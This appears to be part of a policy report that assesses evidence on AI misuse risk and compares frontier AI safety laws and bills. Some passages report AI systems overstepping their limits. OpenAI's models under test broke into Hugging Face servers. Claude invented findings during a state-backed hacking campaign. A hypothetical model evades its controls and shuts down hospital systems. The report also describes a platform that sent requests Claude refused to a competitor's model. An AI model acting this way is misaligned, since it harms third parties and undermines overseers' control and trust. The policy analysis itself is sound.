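AI made a much larger difference when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts with the internet but no AI had taken four of the same tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

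Both studies used models from the same period, so better models cannot explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that answering a question about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AI now outperforms PhD-level experts at planning experiments and working out why they have failed. A regulator cannot infer from this how many novices could do the experiments.

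The laboratory trial is also a poor guide to how much present models help. The volunteers used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A newer model might make fewer mistakes about DNA, and people may become better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because it provided an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. It does show that a model's high score on biology questions is weak evidence that a beginner can use it to make a virus.

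Anthropic, a leading developer, states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with stricter limits on biological requests. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, which tested beginners rather than trained scientists. Because Anthropic is admitting uncertainty rather than reporting a measured danger, its statement gives legislators a good reason to require tests but a weaker reason to forbid a release.

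Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of scientists, and the platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to handle what Claude refused. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. But if the competitor's model was just as useful, Anthropic's refusal made little difference, which is an argument for placing every developer of comparable models under the same duty.

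### Attacks on simulated networks

AI needs no manual skill to attack a computer, so on-screen tests are more realistic in computer security than in biology. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported the first completion of the attack by a model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on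 a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to say that one of these models is twice as good as another, but the general trend is clearer. In February, AISI estimated that the cyber tasks leading models could complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months, measured by how long an expert would take. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

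The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They were small, the model started with access to the network, and no security staff were trying to stop it. AISI says its evidence does not show how the models would do against real systems with active defences.

The tests also had no control group. AISI compared the models with the time an expert would need, not with what a criminal could do using the tools he already had. An experienced gang might complete the same attack without AI, but someone with no training probably could not. The results show large and growing potential for misuse, but how much risk the models add depends on who is using them.

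Some people doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, either model could still do harm, but the result suggests that a duty on only one of the two developers would have prevented little.

### What criminals and states have done

Records of misuse show what attackers achieve against real organisations, though most of these records come from the developers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. It reports that the group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of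 successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

A state-backed group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, so not all of the harm counts towards Claude's marginal risk. Claude's main contribution was probably labour. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though time lost to false results would lower that number. This would increase the number of attempts in the formula even if the success rate stayed the same.

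Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose behaviour resembled Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a theft and extortion group, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work in that theft.

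Anthropic believes that campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled people only a year earlier. That is an informed judgement, but nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done without Claude. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases from those it had caught on its own service. Criminals who ran open-weight models on their own machines would not appear in its records.

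Apart from one case in which someone distilled a model without permission, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most powerful systems, the Claude Fable and Mythos-class models. The attackers used Anthropic's other model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked, which would support a duty to have such safeguards. Or the attackers may not have needed those models, in which case a duty that applied only to a developer's most powerful systems would have missed almost all of this misuse.

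### Whether the danger stays with the largest developers

A duty on a few leading companies will do less good if criminals can soon get the same help elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

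The estimate comes from matching each open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders.

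Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI calculates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A less capable model can still increase the number of attacks if criminals can afford to run it many more times.

AISI did not predict that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 just as quickly. A later test suggests they may not. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block the tasks. The leading companies' models may therefore keep their advantage longer in the most difficult attacks than in ordinary ones.

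A short lag does not make duties on the leading companies pointless, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new hacking ability would cost victims $10 million a month for two years, after which better defences would make it useless. If safeguards keep it from criminals for the first five months, until an open-weight model catches up, they prevent

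5 × $10 million = $50 million

of the $240 million total. If defenders also use those five months to repair enough flaws to halve the later damage, they prevent another

19 × $10 million × 50% = $95 million

In this example, nearly two-thirds of the benefit comes from what defenders do with the extra time. The developer's duty to warn defenders and give them early access to the model is therefore at least as important as its duty to refuse criminals. New abilities usually appear first at leading companies, which is a reason to place the duty to defenders on those companies even if each ability soon spreads.

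The argument is weaker for biology. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other fields, and five months helps defenders less when defences take longer to prepare. A hospital can often install a software update within days, but scientists may need years to develop a vaccine.

A legislature that wants more than a few months' protection would also have to cover developers of capable open-weight models, with rules that apply before publication. Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model, Beam, to refuse harmful requests, and the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of them. But AISI points out that people with a copy of a model can often undo such training easily, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

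Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but the incident does show that a duty to refuse dangerous requests needs an exception for defenders who can prove who they are.

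### The Hugging Face breach

The attackers in that break-in were OpenAI's models, which were undergoing a security test. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of Modal Labs. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models it offers the public. The attackers first ran code on the servers on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not notice until 19 July and connected its models with the breach the next day, although its staff had seen agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May. Identity checks and refusals could not have prevented the harm, because there was no customer to check or refuse.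 Apart from any liability to the victims, the breach therefore supports a duty to supervise models during testing by isolating them, monitoring them and stopping the test when an alarm goes off.

### Which duties the evidence supports

| Evidence | Duty it supports | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Repeating such trials as models improve | How much 2026 models help, and how much any model helps a trained scientist |
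| Biology tests on a computer | Checking who receives detailed help with dangerous biology | Whether better answers lead to success in a laboratory |
| Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its own models | Testing before release, with stronger safeguards when a developer cannot rule out serious help | How great the danger is |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Testing for cyber abilities and warning defenders early | How models perform against active defences, and what attackers could do without them |
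| Documented misuse | Monitoring for misuse on all capable hosted models, including those below the top | How much of the harm would have happened anyway |
| The open-weight lag | Using the leaders' head start to prepare defences, and testing open-weight models before publication | How long the lag will last, and whether it is similar outside computer security |
| The Hugging Face breach | Supervising models during testing | How much AI helps human misusers |

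## What the duties require in current laws and bills

Developers of the largest AI models already have special legal duties in California and the European Union, and they will have them in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. All four laws require developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. None requires permission to release a model. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but in the second half of 2026 some members proposed much heavier duties, including a requirement to get government approval.

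| Law | Starts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from January 2028 | Separate limits for first and later violations |

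Each law applies the same fines to almost all of its duties, but the amounts vary widely between laws. Alder, the invented laboratory with $15 billion in revenue, could owe the EU up to $450 million, 150 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels, which are closer to California's.

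In California and New York, these fines apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases the model, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. Birch, the invented company with one very large model and $40 million in revenue, would be in that position.

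### Assessing severe risks

The three states let developers choose their own tests. A large developer must decide which capabilities could create a catastrophic risk and assess its models for them. It must publish a summary of the results by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so two companies can lawfully set different ones. The summary must also describe how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can say so. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required extensive testing before and after launch.

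Models can also do harm when developers use them internally before release. New York and California therefore require large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In Illinois, developers will send regular summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The New York summaries are confidential and cover only the assessments a developer has carried out.

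Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. The developer must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must reduce the risks it finds as well as describe them. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, usually before or soon after training starts.

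In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Commission that sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must therefore consider cyberattacks that a criminal directs step by step, which seem to fall outside the American definition of catastrophic risk.

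Some American proposals would require the assessment earlier. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would make companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. An assessment before training can only be a forecast, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, but it could persuade a company to improve its security before there is a model to steal.

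### Publishing and following a safety framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. California has required this since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. The Illinois requirement starts in January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York law lists ten topics that the framework must describe in detail, including how the company assesses risks, applies safeguards in response, decides whether to release a model and handles incidents.

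The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but in New York it must keep the full text for five years.

A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises legally binding but also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework says it will not release a model that helps people make pathogens until two outside laboratories have checked the safeguards, while another's says only that it will consider outside advice. If both release such a model without an outside check, the first company has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

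The states have some protection against this. Frameworks must be detailed, so an attorney general could argue that a vague one does not comply. A company that weakens its promises must publicly explain why. How well these rules work will depend on how strictly officials read the documents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

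Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's decision, in SB 53, to let companies design their own practices. AI changes so quickly, they argue, that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The companies have much of the expertise, so California trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. This is a sensible way to learn which precautions work, but it does little for anyone harmed while the state is learning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject.

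A company's staff will often be the first to notice when it breaks its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, according to BillTrack50. It also strengthens legal protection for whistleblowers, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These provisions may matter more than the fines, since the attorney general cannot punish a breach that nobody outside the company knows about.

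### Securing the model

The state laws address theft by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it stops insiders and outsiders from altering or copying the parameters of models it has not yet released, and then to do what it described. The laws do not set a minimum level of protection, and this part of the framework need not cover a model already on the market, even if the company keeps its parameters secret.

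The EU's AI Act requires the developer to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. That is a duty to achieve a result, though the Act does not define "adequate". Under the code of practice, each signatory is to specify the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outside criminals and the company's own staff.

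New York's law and SB 53 require a developer to report the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. By then it would be too late to warn the public. If a foreign government copied Alder's best model and kept it for its own use, neither law would clearly require Alder to tell anyone. Under the EU's code, a serious theft of a model's parameters is itself an incident that signatories should report within five days.

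### Reporting incidents

New York and California define a critical safety incident in the same way. A developer must report an event if

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

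California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, a deadline that Fisher Phillips called aggressive when it appeared in SB 1047. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

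SB 53's reporting deadlines are strict, but its definition of a reportable incident leaves out a great deal. The law was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach is not known to have injured anyone or to have cost anything close to $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if the models had deceived the company to escape its controls, and had done so in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition needs to be wider, because it may not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

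Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

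Several members of Congress also want to widen the reporting duty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarizes Senator Maria Cantwell's framework as including prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. Those reports could arrive before anyone was harmed.

In New York, developers' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office that receives them may share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Secrecy makes sense when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but none of the four laws expressly requires a developer to warn hospitals or software companies when a new model could help people attack them.

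### Outside audits

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as going significantly further than California and New York, because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The audits begin in January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the rules on auditors' access, how long records must be kept and publishing the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as part of a broader move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

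However, much of what the auditors check is whether a developer followed its own framework. If Alder promises to ask its model 50 questions about dangerous viruses, an auditor can confirm that Alder asked all 50 and recorded the answers honestly. But if the questions were too easy, Alder could pass the audit with a dangerous model. Financial auditors can check a company's books against accounting standards, while an AI auditor in Illinois will often have only the company's own plan.

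The EU does not require a general annual audit. Signatories of the code should have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can fine a developer that refuses access. This gives the EU more power than any of the states to investigate whether a model is dangerous, although the Commission does not have to use it.

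*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would give outside checks a larger role. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

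Government evaluators have an advantage over auditors that the developer hires, because the developer cannot replace them with more lenient ones. They could also compare several companies' models and see whether one company was taking fewer precautions than the rest. But the government would have to recruit people with rare skills, and these evaluators might come to see the dangers as the companies they evaluate do.

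### Approval before release

Of the enacted laws, New York's comes closest to requiring a licence, though not very close. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about whether the developer's models are safe. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's running costs.

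After a model is released, the European Commission can require its developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers will work well against a company that hosts its model, but not against copies of an open-weight model.

All three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would let a new regulator in the US Commerce Department block dangerous models.

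| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | The government can withhold approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests and safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders | Government evaluators inside companies |

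A licence and an emergency power differ mainly in what happens when officials are unsure. Suppose inconclusive tests suggest that a model might help someone make a pathogen. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under FRONTIER, it could release the model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show from such tests. A licence therefore suits models that could cause irreversible harm, but for ordinary models it would delay useful products while preventing little harm.

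Even a strict licence would not prevent harm from unreleased models if it applied only to releases. OpenAI, for example, was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face. FRONTIER's emergency orders could also suspend a model's development or internal use, Crowell & Moring explain, and SAFE would require its tests before internal use.

SAFE also addresses the possibility that AI systems will design their successors with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or how much the company put into developing them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's outline suggests a milder rule,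 a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If the cyber tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they would be

2^(18 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 14

times as long by the time the main duties began. A legislature could shorten the wait by starting with duties that need little preparation, such as access for government testers, and adding detailed standards later.

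Two other proposals would limit what companies may build or operate. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

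Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Amodei's later outline is stronger because it would let the government block models that independent tests showed to be unsafe.

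### Whether state laws would survive

A federal law could also override the duties that states impose. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

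Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose Congress required annual audits and gave developers five days to report incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but New York requires no audits. A judge who compared the two laws duty by duty would keep the 72-hour deadline, while one who compared them as a whole might strike it down. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that courts should compare each duty separately.

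None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but none is close to passing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, while a Republican remains president. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, SAFE alone among the three had sponsors from both parties. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

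### One release and two attacks

The enacted laws are easiest to compare through a single case. Suppose Alder, which has signed the EU's code of practice, decides on 1 September 2027 to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it on 1 March 2028. All four laws are fully in force by then.

Alder must notify the European Commission by 15 September 2027. Under the code it must also give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the day of release, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The states require much less about this model before release. Alder's framework is already public, and its disclosure statement is on file in New York. If Alder assesses the risks of its own internal use of the new model, it includes them in its next quarterly summary. By 1 March it publishes one report that can serve all three states. An auditor in Illinois will check Alder's compliance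 sometime that year, possibly months after the release.

Suppose Alder's tests show that the model gives novices serious help with pathogens, and Alder has promised in its framework not to release such a model without stronger safeguards. Releasing in March instead of April is worth $100 million to the company. If it breaks that promise, it risks a $1 million fine in California and another in New York for a first violation. If those were the only penalties, a company that cared only about money would release the model. The possible EU fine of $450 million might deter it, as might lawsuits or the loss of customers.

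At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, Alder learns that its model took part in an attack on hospitals in Chicago and Rotterdam. One patient has died in each city, but the danger has passed. In one version, a gang directed the model step by step. In the other, a hospital supplier gave the model a routine maintenance task, and the model evaded its controls and shut the systems down.

| First report due | A gang directed the model | The model evaded control |
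|---|---|---|
| California | None | 21 March |
| New York | None | 9 a.m., 9 March |
| Illinois | Probably none | 9 a.m., 9 March |
| EU, under the code | 16 March at the latest | 16 March at the latest |

If the model evades Alder's control and people die, California, New York and Illinois all require a report. If a gang directs the model, California and New York do not require one, because nobody stole the model, Alder did not lose control of it, the model did not deceive Alder, and two deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Illinois probably does not require one either, since its core duties closely follow the other two laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. The EU requires a report in both cases because people died. Alder would have to report sooner if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

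The state laws therefore require a report when the model acts on its own but not when a criminal uses it to cause the same deaths. This is strange, since the laws are partly meant to deal with misuse. A legislature could fix this by requiring a report of any death or serious injury to which the model materially contributed, whether it acted on its own or a person used it to cause the harm.

The patients' families could not sue Alder under the RAISE Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it in court. They could still sue for ordinary negligence, but Alder could argue that the gang was responsible. Some members of Congress want to make such claims easier. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would create new rights to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended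 actions against third parties, so it fits the case of the model that evaded control better than that of the model that obeyed the gang.

### Whether the duties grow with the danger

The state laws impose much the same duties on any company that counts as large, whatever its models can do. The company must publish a framework and release reports, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an audit. The main exception is the deadline for incident reports, which shortens to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

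A company's framework can require more safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous, and the RAISE Act expressly allows thresholds with several tiers. But the company chooses the tiers and what happens at each one. New York's legislators repeated California's words about due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, again only in a statement of intent, which an attorney general cannot enforce.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes three levels of duty in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Every developer above the compute threshold would have had to report incidents and publish reports on its models. Developers with enough revenue and AI spending would also have needed a safety framework, an annual audit and registration, and very large developers formed a further category. The duties would have grown with a company's budget rather than its models' capabilities. In *Obernolte, Trahan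 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, a supporter praises the link to spending for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

Under the EU's rules, a developer's duties depend more directly on the danger. A developer that finds a greater risk must do more to reduce it, and the Commission can demand further measures if its own evaluation shows that the developer has not done enough. Under MONITOR and SAFE, officials would also examine the particular model before deciding whether to allow its public release.

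### Who decides what is safe enough

California, New York and Illinois mostly let developers decide whether to release a risky model, but earlier bills would have prohibited some releases. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if it determined that the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act has no such ban. The original ban would have depended on the developer's own judgement, but it would have made some releases unlawful regardless of what the company had promised.

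The EU's AI Act sets a standard by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and to proceed with a model only if its risk is below that level. Companies therefore still partly write their own commitments, but the Commission can reject poor ones because signatories remain bound by the Act.

SAFE would go furthest, by having the government write the standards. Nobody has written them yet, and the current state of testing would make that difficult. Officials would have to decide, for example, how many more novices a model may help to make a virus before its release becomes unacceptable, even though the best laboratory trial was inconclusive about whether AI helped at all. They could start with standards for what is easier to check, such as whether a company's safeguards withstand skilled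 testers for a set number of days.

Legislators could also require reasonable care and leave the details to judges and regulators. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. A duty of reasonable care, like the ordinary negligence rule, would require more care as the danger increased, without any list of tiers, and a company couldn't escape it by promising less. However, developers would be less certain about what they had to do.

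## Whether voluntary promises would do as well, and what binding duties cost

Leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks about two years before any law required them. These promises might give the public much of the protection of a law at lower cost, provided the companies keep them even when doing so is expensive. A law may be worth its cost if the companies drop them under pressure.

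### What the companies promised

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

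Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight signatories had not. Nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for holding back a release and eight gave conditions for stopping development, but Cohere's gave neither. Some promises were firmer than others. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

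### The June order and the White House accord

The American government added its own voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order that Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the government asks companies for access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws. Hospitals, banks and utilities could then repair the flaws a new model finds before criminals can use the model.

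Earlier drafts allowed the government 90 days. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that some industry officials wanted as few as 14. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he expected the order to apply only to models that were a clear step up in hacking ability.

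On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways
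2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

The accord says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and Trump described it only as morally binding.

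The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement to that effect after a meeting on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also reports the deadline but calls the accord nonbinding, so missing the deadline would break no law. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to check against. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by then.

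Even so, the accord has two advantages over the state laws. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring audits. The accord's first commitment also covers models that break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, while California's reporting rules may not cover them.

### Whether the government already blocks releases

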